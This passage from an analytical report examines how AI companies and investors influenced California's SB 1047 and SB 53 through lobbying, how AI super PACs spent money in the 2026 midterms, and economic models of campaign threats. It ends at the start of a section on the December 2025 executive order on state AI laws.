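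*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 2,664 public comments that federal agencies received on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the businesses' rate. This is the opposite of what one might expect if companies lobby by giving officials technical evidence.

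Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. However, they could not measure whether any comment changed a rule, and companies can also make their case in private. The California letters show what companies asked of the officials who would decide on a specific bill, SB 1047.

### SB 1047 and the August amendments

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Phillips-Robins and Singer describe it as the first state or national bill to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol, hire an outside auditor, report safety incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut their models down. They would also have had to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model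 would not cause a critical harm, such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Cloud companies would have had to check the identity of customers who bought large amounts of computing power.

The bill would also have created a regulator, the Frontier Model Division. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, the division would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, which company officers would have had to sign under penalty of perjury. The attorney general could have sought fines of 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, or 30% for repeat violations, even if no harm had occurred. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024).

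Over the summer, companies and investors took their objections to the Assembly. On July 23 Anthropic (2024) sent Buffy Wicks, the chair of the Appropriations Committee, a long list of changes that would win its support. On August 2 Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent Wiener a point-by-point attack on the bill. On August 6 NVCA (2024), the venture capital industry's trade association, told Wicks that the bill could stifle innovation and harm California's economy. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reports that Meta's state policy manager thought the bill would be hard to fix.

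On August 15 Wicks's committee, one of the bill's decision points, passed it with amendments from Wiener. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* goes through the amendments clause by clause. Calvin, who wrote it, was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill, so his guide is an example of the free labor that groups supply to their allies.

The amendments eliminated the Frontier Model Division and gave its main responsibilities to an existing agency. They removed the perjury clause and limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care," a standard that courts use in negligence cases. A developer would have to take the precautions that a reasonable person would take, rather than vouch for how a model would turn out.

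Anthropic had asked for most of this. It wanted the bill to drop the division and the references to perjury, sharply limit fines imposed before any harm had occurred, and have courts consider the quality of a company's safety protocol when deciding whether the company had been careful. It got all of these at least in part, but it did not get a longer deadline for reporting incidents or the removal of identity checks on cloud customers.

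Some amendments made the bill stricter. Developers now had to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with redactions, instead of only sending them to the state. The state could set binding rules for auditors, and the attorney general could seek fines against auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings.

The evidence of industry influence is unusually strong here because Wiener, the bill's sponsor, acknowledged it. He told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quotes a statement in which he said they addressed "core concerns from industry leaders." These statements don't show whether he found the arguments convincing or needed the votes. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, told the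 Los Angeles Times that some of the changes might make the bill more likely to pass.

The concessions won Wiener very little support. In a second letter, on August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs," but said it was not certain. On the day the committee approved the bill, eight California Democrats in the U.S. House had urged Newsom to veto it. In a follow-up letter to the Assembly speaker, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) credited the amendments with adding flexibility and clarity but still saw "substantial problems." Russell Wald of Stanford's AI institute thought the changes appeased a couple of leading AI companies and did little for academics and open-source developers.

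The Senate approved the amended bill on August 29 by 30 votes to 9, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Only one senator had opposed the earlier, stricter version.

### Which objections had merit

Several objections identified real mistakes in the bill. The original version required developers to specify their safety tests before training a model. Anthropic pointed out that training can last months and that nobody can list every test in advance. Anthropic also found wording that might have prevented outsiders from testing a model until someone had tested it. Andreessen Horowitz complained that people who modified an existing model could fall under the bill however little they spent. Wiener fixed two of these problems without weakening the bill's purpose. His amendments moved the deadline for specifying tests from before training to before release, and exempted anyone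 who spent less than $10 million on computing power to fine-tune a model.

Anthropic's main argument was also reasonable. Nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, so a state agency could easily require the wrong ones. The company's own safety policy was less than a year old, and staff had found it ambiguous in many places when they first applied it to a product. This uncertainty is a good reason to let companies choose their own precautions, but a much weaker reason to object to audits or incident reports, which would help a state find out what works.

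The argument about start-ups was weaker. Andreessen Horowitz claimed that even early-stage AI companies routinely spent more than $100 million on training. Its evidence was that many had raised more than that from investors, but the bill counted the cost of training a single model, and a company may spread its funding over several models, salaries and other expenses. The firm also objected both that the computing threshold would soon be out of date and that the regulator could update it. The firm was right that the bill set no limits on the power to update, but legislators could have added limits without removing the power.

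Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the bill was unnecessary because existing law bans bioweapons and large cyberattacks. Those laws punish the attacker, whereas SB 1047 was meant to make developers take steps to prevent an attack. Anthropic thought this difference mattered because an AI developer, unlike a laptop maker, can train its product to refuse to help a terrorist plan an attack. People who doubt that such training works reliably, or that AI adds much to what attackers can already do, will see less value in the bill.

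Other requests mostly protected companies. Anthropic wanted fifteen days to report an incident instead of 72 hours, citing only its experience that a short deadline would distract the people dealing with the problem. But a short first notice would not take much time, and New York later kept the 72-hour deadline. Anthropic also wanted the bill's whistleblower protections to cover only employees who reported false statements about a safety protocol or failures to follow it. An employee who thought the protocol itself was inadequate would have gained no new protection. The company had a better case for excluding contractors, since the bill's wording could have applied even to food vendors, but a narrower exemption would have solved that problem.

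### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he called for rules based on empirical evidence.

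*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticizes this demand for evidence, which the House members had also made. It argues that waiting for strong evidence can prevent governments from gathering it, and that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used similar demands to delay regulation. It also cautions that people who call for evidence-based policy are a varied group. The paper's argument supports SB 1047's audits and incident reports, which would have produced evidence, more strongly than it supports the bill's liability and shutdown clauses.

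Newsom objected that SB 1047 applied only to large models, but this was probably not the deciding reason for his veto. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

Lobbying may not have decided the veto either. The bill's industry opponents wanted a veto, but members of Congress from Newsom's own party had also asked him for one. He was not opposed to regulating AI in general, as his office announced that he had signed seventeen other bills on generative AI in the previous thirty days. The parts of SB 1047 that are missing from SB 53, above all the liability clause, are a better guide to what he would not accept than his veto message.

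### SB 53

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that a group of experts would help California develop rules for AI. Its leaders included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, appeared in June 2025. It favored public disclosure of safety practices, outside assessment of risks, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents, but it did not endorse any bill.

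The group had ties to the earlier fight through Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047 and co-founded World Labs, a start-up in which Andreessen Horowitz had invested. Casper and colleagues criticized an earlier article that called for evidence-based AI policy, on the grounds that five of its seventeen authors, including Li, had not disclosed ties to companies. Even so, the group's report supported outside assessments and whistleblower protections, which many companies disliked.

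Wiener rewrote SB 53 in July 2025 to follow the report. Until then it had dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Disclosure replaced liability as the main way to influence developers. Phillips-Robins and Singer note that developers would have had to publish a safety protocol and, for each major new model, a report detailing its safety tests and the reasons for releasing it. They would also have had to assess the risks of models they used only internally and publish the results, which no major developer was doing at the time.

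Legislators weakened the bill in the weeks before the final vote in September. The San Francisco Public Press reported that amendments cut the fines, narrowed the whistleblower protections, relaxed the reporting rules and removed outside audits.

The enacted law limits fines to $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, a developer that had used $100 million worth of computing power to train a model could have faced a fine of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The enacted law's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who discovers a danger may not qualify.

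Dated texts record the change to the reporting rules. Phillips-Robins and Singer describe a July version of the bill that would have required developers to report unauthorized access to a model's weights. The enacted law requires a report only after a death or injury, and New York later copied this narrower wording. The audit requirement is harder to trace. Phillips-Robins and Singer found none in the bill on July 10, so legislators must have added one later that summer and then removed it.

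The table compares what Anthropic requested in July 2024 with the two bills.

| Anthropic's request for SB 1047 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| No Frontier Model Division | Yes, but another agency gained some of its powers | Yes |
| Before any harm, penalties mainly for breaking or misrepresenting a company's own safety plan | Partly; the attorney general could still ask a court for an order before any harm | Largely; fines cover failures to publish, report, tell the truth or follow the plan |
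| Shared liability if a poor safety plan contributes to a catastrophe | Yes | No liability clause |
| Fifteen days to report an incident | No | Yes |
| No identity checks on cloud customers | No | Yes |
| Narrower whistleblower protections | Only slightly | Partly; fewer employees qualify |

Anthropic lost the argument over the reporting deadline and the cloud checks in 2024, but SB 53 gave it what it wanted on both. The fifteen-day deadline was already in the bill in July 2025, so someone who looked only at later amendments would miss this concession. Wiener may have been trying to win the company's support in advance, or he may have come to agree with it.

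SB 53 also omits a liability rule that Anthropic proposed in 2024, so on liability it requires less of companies than one of them had offered. Under that proposal, a developer would share liability if its safety plan fell short of best practices and this contributed to a catastrophe. People harmed by an AI system can still sue under ordinary negligence law, but they have no statute that ties a developer's liability to the quality of its safety plan.

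### Dilution or a second policy

After SB 1047 was defeated, Wiener started again with a different approach, so SB 53 is not a diluted version of the earlier bill. The expert report is a good explanation for his move from liability to disclosure. It was public, it came out before the July rewrite, and Newsom had commissioned it, which made a bill based on it harder for him to veto. But Wiener had also seen a stronger bill fail when he chose what to propose, so the industry's victory in 2024 could have weakened SB 53 before anyone lobbied on it.

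The late amendments to SB 53 are a clearer case of dilution, and they can't be attributed to the expert report. Removing audits and protecting fewer whistleblowers went against the report's general direction. Its main recommendations did not include lower fines or a narrower duty to report stolen model weights.

The timing suggests that industry pressure played a part. Technology lobbyists had told Wiener that they disliked early versions of the bill, according to the San Francisco Public Press, and *Rolling Stone* reported that industry representatives had descended on the Capitol in the last few weeks. The evidence is direct for the higher revenue threshold, which an Assembly committee attributed to opposition. Newsom's office also had to bargain before the final vote, so it may have asked for other changes.

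Lobbying records show that Anthropic spent $200,000 lobbying on SB 53, which it eventually endorsed, but not which clauses it wanted to change, so they don't settle the question.

Private correspondence between lobbyists and legislators could answer this, but it is closed to the public. The San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener for documents about his contacts with the industry in late summer 2025 and got no response. Legislative officials refused to release them, citing an exemption for lawmakers' correspondence in California's Legislative Open Records Act. The letters about SB 1047 are available, but companies may be more careful in a formal letter to a committee chair than in a private email. Without the private messages from 2025, it is impossible to tell whether a company, the governor's office or Wiener himself first proposed the change to the rule on stolen weights.

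## Campaign money as reward and as threat

Some of what lobbyists tell legislators concerns the legislators' own careers, and campaign money makes it more persuasive. The simplest use of money is a gift to a candidate's campaign, but federal law lets one political action committee give a House candidate at most $10,000 across a primary and a general election. The law does not cap outside spending, such as a super PAC's advertisements for or against a candidate.

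A group can also threaten to spend money against a legislator who supports a bill. The threat costs nothing unless the group carries it out, and it does not appear in public filings. Threats are therefore much harder to study than gifts or advertisements, and they may also be more effective.

### Why recorded spending can understate influence

In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, the economists Chamon and Kaplan (2013) suggest that legislators may support an industry partly to stop it from funding their opponents. The money an industry holds back for this purpose never shows up as a contribution, which could help explain why industries contribute so little compared with what they receive. Federal support was worth about $1 billion to American sugar producers in 1998, for example, yet the industry's committees contributed only $2.8 million over the two-year election cycle. Some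 researchers had concluded that interest groups give so little because contributions don't buy much.

The model has two candidates and one interest group, which cares about a single policy. Voters dislike the policy, but campaign spending also sways them. The group first tells each candidate how much it will give, depending on what both candidates promise. Each candidate then decides how far to support the policy, knowing that support will lose some votes and that a better-funded opponent would take others.

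Suppose the group gives a candidate *g* dollars and the opponent *h* dollars, and threatens to give the opponent *T* dollars if the candidate refuses to help. In the simplest version of the model, the most support the group can get from the candidate is *T* + *g* − *h*. Support here means the votes a candidate is willing to lose over the policy, measured in the campaign money needed to win them back.

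In Chamon and Kaplan's example, a group gives $2,000 to the stronger candidate and threatens to give $10,000 to the weaker one. The stronger candidate then provides $12,000 worth of support. The weaker candidate, facing the same threat in reverse, provides $8,000 worth. The group gets $20,000 worth of support in total, while the public record shows a $2,000 contribution.

If a candidate gives in to a threat, the group keeps its money, so it loses nothing by threatening to spend as much as it can afford. It can also use the same money to threaten many candidates at once. The sugar committees had about $800,000 in reserve. If each of the 435 House winners had feared that the whole reserve might go to an opponent, the threats would have added up to $348 million. The legal cap lowered the total, but Chamon and Kaplan still put it at up to $48 million, 40 times what the committees gave to House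 candidates.

In 2010, *Citizens United* and a related ruling removed the cap on outside spending. Chamon and Kaplan predicted that this would increase interest groups' influence, even if the largest groups ended up spending less.

The same reasoning applies to a $10 million fund that opposes a safety bill that twenty legislators might support. Divided equally as gifts, the money would give each legislator $500,000, but the fund can threaten each of them with the full $10 million because any of the twenty could be the one it attacks. If all of them decline to support the bill, the fund spends nothing and can make the same threat the following year.

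If one legislator defies the fund, it can spend the full $10 million against that person, but it has nothing left for the other nineteen until donors refill it. If all twenty defy it, the fund can attack one of them hard or spend $500,000 against each. So the threat works best when each legislator expects the others to give in. The threat is weaker if a rival fund promises to defend any legislator who is attacked.

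The example also shows why a group might spend heavily against a legislator who has already defied it. The money comes too late to change that legislator's mind, but it convinces other legislators that the threat is real.

Chamon and Kaplan tested some of the model's predictions on House elections from 1984 to 1990. Committees that gave to both parties hardly ever gave to both candidates in the same race. Even in the closest races, two-sided giving made up only 7.4% of these committees' contributions, while standard models predict close to 100%. The committees also gave more to safe winners than to candidates in close races. These patterns fit the model, but a group that only wanted access to people in power would also give to likely winners.

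Chamon and Kaplan admit that explicit threats are hard to document. Their main example is the tobacco industry, whose committees split their money almost evenly between the parties in 1990 but gave 79% to Republicans by 1998, after Democrats supported laws against the industry.

The model leaves out several things that matter for AI. It has only one interest group, so nobody defends a threatened candidate. It covers general elections but not primaries. It also assumes that spending always helps the intended side, although voters may resent the spender. Low spending cannot confirm the theory, because a group with great influence and a group with none could both spend nothing.

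### Fairshake, the template

AI's super PACs follow a model the cryptocurrency industry built in 2024. According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), the industry's main network, Fairshake, raised a very large fund, attacked candidates who opposed the rules it wanted, and supported allies and potential allies in both parties. Molly White, who tracks federal election filings, reports in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026) that crypto committees spent $132.9 million on 67 congressional seats in 2024.

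The largest share, $40.1 million, went to the Ohio Senate race, where the Democratic incumbent, Sherrod Brown, lost. Fairshake quickly took credit. Brian Armstrong of the crypto exchange Coinbase said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career," a remark quoted in White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Crypto money probably didn't decide the race, since Ohio also voted for Trump by a wide margin that year. But Armstrong's remark was useful to the industry either way, because other politicians only had to believe that the money might have decided it.

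Fairshake also claimed to have backed the winner in 91% of its races in 2024. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argues that Fairshake inflates such figures by spending small amounts on candidates who are going to win anyway. This spending rewards loyal legislators and makes the network look more powerful than it is.

### Leading the Future and its first target

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funding. Besides the Brockmans, its donors include the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity. *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. The network has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican arm, American Mission.

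Reports differ on how much the group has raised. In April, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the group and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million. In June, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) gave a figure of more than $75 million raised and cited OpenSecrets, which tracks campaign money, for a figure of $23.5 million spent. The larger fundraising figure covers affiliated groups and may include donations promised but not yet paid.

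Leading the Future says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to write it. An article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office notes that the group and its rival, Public First, both accept some safeguards and agree on protecting children online. They differ most over whether a federal standard should preempt state laws. So a candidate who sponsors a strong state law is a more natural target for Leading the Future than one who talks about AI safety in general.

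In November 2025 the group announced that its first target would be Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. It said that bills like his threatened American competitiveness and national security (Newsio, 2025). Bores used the announcement to ask for donations the same morning. In *Alex Bores*, an article for *The Nation*, Bores (2026) recalled that the group first pledged "millions" against him and raised this to at least $10 million three weeks later. He also wrote that its founders had publicly said they wanted to "make an example" of him.

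The group's first advertisement attacked the RAISE Act as part of a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. Bores's supporters complained that later ones left out AI and attacked him for having worked at Palantir, even though Palantir's co-founder was one of the group's donors. Advertisements elsewhere also avoided the subject. The Texas Tribune (2026) described one that American Mission spent about $372,000 to run for Chris Gober, a Republican congressional candidate in Texas. The advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior" and cited technology investment, but did not explicitly mention AI.

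This approach makes sense if the group wants to win elections, because its view of AI is unpopular. An NBC News poll in March 2026 found that 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. The approach also makes the election results harder to interpret, because voters who turn against a candidate over a former employer have not expressed a view on AI safety law. Other politicians, however, know who paid for the advertisements and why.

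Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Its co-founder Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, told Newsday (2026) that it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic contributed. Sledge says that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to the super PAC network. Anthropic gave its own money to a nonprofit, on the condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections.

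### New York's 12th District

On June 23, 2026, Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, by 39.1% to 35.0%. Both AI networks had made the race their largest fight. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* gave early spending figures in March. Later figures come from NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026), Newsday, and Stan.

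| Source and date | Against Bores | For Bores | Whose support the last figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, March 2026 | $1.95 million | $602,208 | Public First's side |
| Newsday, before the primary | $7.6 million | More than $10 million | Groups with some Anthropic funding |
| NOTUS, primary night | About $8 million | About $13 million | Public First |
| Rogelberg, June 26 | $8 million | $19 million | All pro-safety AI committees |
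| Stan, November 5 | More than $8.1 million | About $15 million | Public First |

The sources agree on what Leading the Future spent but differ on the support for Bores, mainly because they count different committees. Sledge's analysis of federal filings in October put the two networks' combined spending on him at $21.3 million, which matches the NOTUS figures. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, an Anthropic investor, also pledged about $3.5 million, which may explain part of Rogelberg's higher number.

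The result is weak evidence that the money worked, though NOTUS called it one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. If Leading the Future wanted to keep supporters of AI regulation out of that seat, it failed, because Lasher had cosponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. Carson told Newsday before the vote that Lasher was also very good on AI and that "we win either way." In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not take his cues from either of the big AI companies.

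Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. Governor Hochul, former mayor Michael Bloomberg and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, had endorsed him, and a Bloomberg-backed super PAC spent $10 million supporting him. Prediction markets already had him well ahead in March. Bores's AI allies spent 1.6 to 2.4 times as much as his attackers, depending on the count. The race was close enough that the attacks may still have caused Bores's loss, but nobody can separate their effect from everything else.

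Some of Bores's allies argue that the attacks helped him. Nathan Calvin, who wrote the guide to the SB 1047 amendments and is now Encode's general counsel, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, he credited the backlash with bringing Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. He added that Leading the Future didn't celebrate Bores's defeat.

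The polls do not support this as clearly as Calvin suggests. In March, Public First's poll had Bores at 20% and Leading the Future's had him at 11%, so he gained between 15 and 24 points by primary day. But Lasher, who was not the one under attack, gained between 20 and 33 points. Many voters were still undecided in March, so most of the leading candidates could expect to gain as those voters decided.

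The evidence for a backlash among donors is better. Larsen told Newsday in a statement that he got involved in the race because of "OpenAI's threats" against candidates who want AI rules. The threats came from Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president helps fund. Public First exists largely to oppose that group, like the rival fund in the $10 million example that defends whoever comes under attack. A legislator who watched the race would have learned that sponsoring a safety law can attract a lot of money from opponents and more from supporters.

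### State races

On the same day as the New York primary, Doug Fiefia won a Republican primary for the Utah Senate. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and he campaigned against AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money. He told Axios that he would keep working on AI in the Senate. His win is good evidence that a Republican can defy the industry and the administration and still win a primary. It is weaker evidence about the effect of campaign money, because the best-documented pressure on him came from the White House, not a super PAC.

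Money could do the most to weaken safety policy in state elections, since states have written most of that policy. LexisNexis' *AI Industry Looking to Spend Big on State Races Next Year* (2025) reported at the end of September that the industry had launched three super PACs within weeks, and projected that they would spend more than $100 million, largely on state races. The count matches Leading the Future plus the two committees for which Meta had set aside tens of millions of dollars each. Leading the Future has also funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, another state where politicians are fighting over AI rules.

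Meta's committees could have a large effect on state legislative races, which usually cost far less than congressional ones. A sum that hardly matters in a U.S. Senate race can exceed a state candidate's whole budget. The main trackers of AI money rely on federal filings and cover federal races, so their totals can miss spending by state committees. Meta's plans became public around the time California legislators were cutting the fines and audits from SB 53. Nobody has shown a connection, but in Chamon and Kaplan's theory, a fund of tens of millions of dollars can influence legislators before it spends anything.

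### The November results

By November 3, 2026, AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to Tech Influence Watch. About $50 million of that was meant to help Democrats and $29 million to help Republicans. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) cites the same tracker's mid-August total of $55.5 million. These figures combine spending by Public First and Leading the Future, so they don't show how much money went to opponents of state safety laws.

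In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had a large reserve, and many observers expected it to spend heavily in the fall. By October 26, it had spent only $7.4 million on general election races, according to *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's analysis. Sledge calculated that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

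Sledge thinks the committees retreated because the public had turned against AI and data centers. This is plausible, since the committees had spent most of their primary money on contested races. But the theory of threats offers another explanation. It predicts that an interest group will give mostly to safe winners, whose votes it needs later, and rely on threats in close races. Fairshake spread small sums across safe seats in the same way when its industry was less unpopular.

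The group did spend heavily on one competitive race, the South Carolina Senate election. Stan reported on November 5 that two super PACs linked to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. On November 4, White counted nearly $4.1 million in AI money, including spending on Graham's primary runoff. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline."

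Candidates backed by AI money lost other races too. By White's count, a conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, spent just over $1 million on the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, $810,000 in Maine, and smaller amounts in Iowa and Kansas. All four lost. In North Carolina's 1st District, Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win the Republican primary. A group that wants stronger AI rules then spent $612,000 against her, and the Democratic incumbent won.

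Public First had a mixed record. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican incumbent in Colorado, who lost. It also spent $960,000 supporting Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican, in a primary, but he lost in November.

Party affiliation explains much of this pattern. Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, and most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races lost. So the results don't clearly show that voters preferred Public First's policies to Leading the Future's. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) thinks that anger over data centers helped the Democrats, and voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But opposition to a data center is usually about electricity bills, water or noise, and it doesn't commit a new senator to supporting audits of frontier models.

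The crypto industry did worse in the election. By White's count, it spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. Fairshake backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Two weeks later, Political Wire's *Crypto Faces a Blue Wave Reckoning* (2026) quoted a Politico report that crypto lobbyists were meeting "a wall of resentment" as they tried to repair relations with Democrats.

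### Failure, backlash or warning

The money had little effect on who sits in Congress. Leading the Future had a fund of more than $100 million and, by Stan's account, ended the campaign with just over $20 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future supported many winners, but most of them were going to win anyway. These legislators may still feel they owe the group something, but that will not be visible until Congress votes on preemption.

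The money did partly backfire. The attack on Bores brought him donors and national attention, and gave candidates like Fiefia an opponent to campaign against. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI." But he lost, and AI was still a minor issue for most voters. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey in which AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues, although it had gained more in importance than any other. A backlash that depends on public attention may not help a state legislator whose race gets little coverage.

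The money may instead have mainly affected politicians whom nobody attacked. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such committees are partly "sending a signal to other politicians." An adviser to Bores told The New Republic that the signal was a warning to members of Congress that regulating AI means "complete political destruction." Both described the purpose of the spending, but neither offered evidence that it had worked.

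The evidence that fear of super PACs has made legislators drop or soften AI bills is thin. No legislator appears to have said so publicly, though few would admit it. The closest evidence is Bores's claim in *The Nation* that Democratic leaders had told candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI. He didn't name anyone, and party leaders could have given the same advice because voters cared more about other issues.

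Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Fortune (2026) that state legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that Republicans were among the sponsors. This is some evidence against a broad chilling effect. But introducing a bill is easy, and many of these bills deal with how people use AI rather than with frontier developers. A legislator who was afraid of Leading the Future could still sponsor a bill on chatbots or deepfakes. A chilling effect would be easier to see in the terms of the strictest bills, or in how many legislators were willing to be their lead sponsor.

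Governor Hochul is the most important possible case. Bores told *Rolling Stone* that when he learned the group would target him, his reaction was "Oh, this is a message to the governor." Fox News quoted him as saying that the group wanted Hochul to worry that it might target her next. When Fox News asked for comment, her office defended her record on AI and called New York's approach a model for the nation.

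The super PAC's advertisements probably came too late to influence Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act, but the group had named Bores as its target three weeks before she sent the rewrite to lawmakers. She had time to consider the threat, so the timing still fits Bores's theory, though the lobbying for California's wording may have been enough on its own. Bores also had a reason to blame the super PAC, since he was campaigning against it.

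According to Newsday, Leading the Future accepted the modified law but kept attacking Bores, the bill's sponsor. In Chamon and Kaplan's model, a threat works because giving in prevents the attack. Here the governor gave the industry much of what it wanted, and the group punished the sponsor anyway. A state legislator could reasonably conclude that accepting a weaker bill offers no protection, and that the only safe choice is not to sponsor a bill at all. A legislator could also conclude that there is little reason to compromise if the attack is coming either way.

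## Threats: withheld federal funds, lawsuits and subpoenas

A super PAC can threaten a politician's career. The federal government can threaten a state's budget or sue the state, and a company in a lawsuit can subpoena private documents from its critics. Some of this is ordinary politics or law, though advocates tend to call all of it intimidation.

### Persuasion, offers, threats and intimidation

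Persuasion changes what officials believe about a policy, its effects or its prospects. An offer is a promise to give officials something they want if they cooperate. A threat is a promise to make them, or the people they represent, worse off if they don't. A warning also predicts harm, but the person giving it doesn't control whether the harm happens. Intimidation uses fear or heavy burdens to stop people from taking part in policymaking. It often targets them personally and can come without any demand.

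Persuasion, threats and intimidation are harder to tell apart in practice. Suppose a trade group's lawyer tells a state senator that a bill's disclosure rules probably violate the First Amendment. If the lawyer believes this, it is persuasion, because a court would decide the question. If the lawyer adds that the group will sue, it becomes a threat, because the group chooses whether to file. The threat is fair if the legal claim is serious, but it comes close to intimidation if the group expects to lose and only wants to make the state spend money defending itself.

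Suppose an attorney general tells a developer that she will seek a fine unless it publishes the safety plan the law requires. This threat is legitimate because a valid law sets both the duty and the penalty, and the company can contest the fine in court. If she offered to drop the case in return for the company's silence on a new bill, she would be using her power for a purpose the law does not allow.

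The hardest case to judge is a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. Suppose a company's rival sues it, and a small nonprofit files a brief supporting the rival. The company can reasonably ask whether the rival funds the nonprofit, but it has much less reason to ask for every message the nonprofit has sent about an unrelated bill. Even that request may break no rule, since lawyers often start with broad requests and expect the other side to object. The nonprofit needs a lawyer whatever the company's motive, and outsiders can see that burden but can rarely prove why the company imposed it.

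Whether a condition on public money is an offer or a threat depends on what the recipient already expected. A new federal grant with conditions is an offer, but if the federal government adds a condition to money a state has already planned to spend, the state will experience it as a threat.

A threat can also reduce the benefit a group needs to offer an official. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models a group that can use both bribes and threats on the same official. The title is Spanish for "silver or lead," the choice between a bribe and a bullet that drug cartels gave Colombian judges. Suppose an official would abandon a policy only for a benefit worth $100,000. If the group can also credibly threaten a loss worth $80,000, a benefit of just over $20,000 is enough, because accepting it also avoids the loss.

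In their model, Dal Bó and colleagues count legal harassment and media smear campaigns as punishments, along with violence. They point out that if interest groups only made offers, politicians would have no reason to complain of pressure, since they could turn the offers down.

Dal Bó and colleagues give an extreme example of Chamon and Kaplan's point that a group may rarely need to carry out a threat. In June 2002 the Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded that 463 of the country's 1,098 mayors resign. Two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned.

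They also add an earlier stage, in which people decide whether to enter public life by comparing the rewards of office with what they could earn privately. Threats make office less attractive, so able people stay out. For AI policy, this would mean fewer legislators willing to sponsor a strict bill.

Making bribes less effective can also lead a group to rely more on threats. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the 2026 article *Plata y Plomo* found that higher pay for officials reduced misconduct but led criminal groups to turn from bribery to violence. The behavior of criminal groups is weak evidence of how often AI companies make threats, but it does suggest that limiting gifts to politicians will not necessarily reduce the pressure on them.

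### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, declares a policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order. Only Congress, or an agency using power Congress gave it, can preempt one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this objection within days. The order therefore relies on lawsuits and withholding federal funds.

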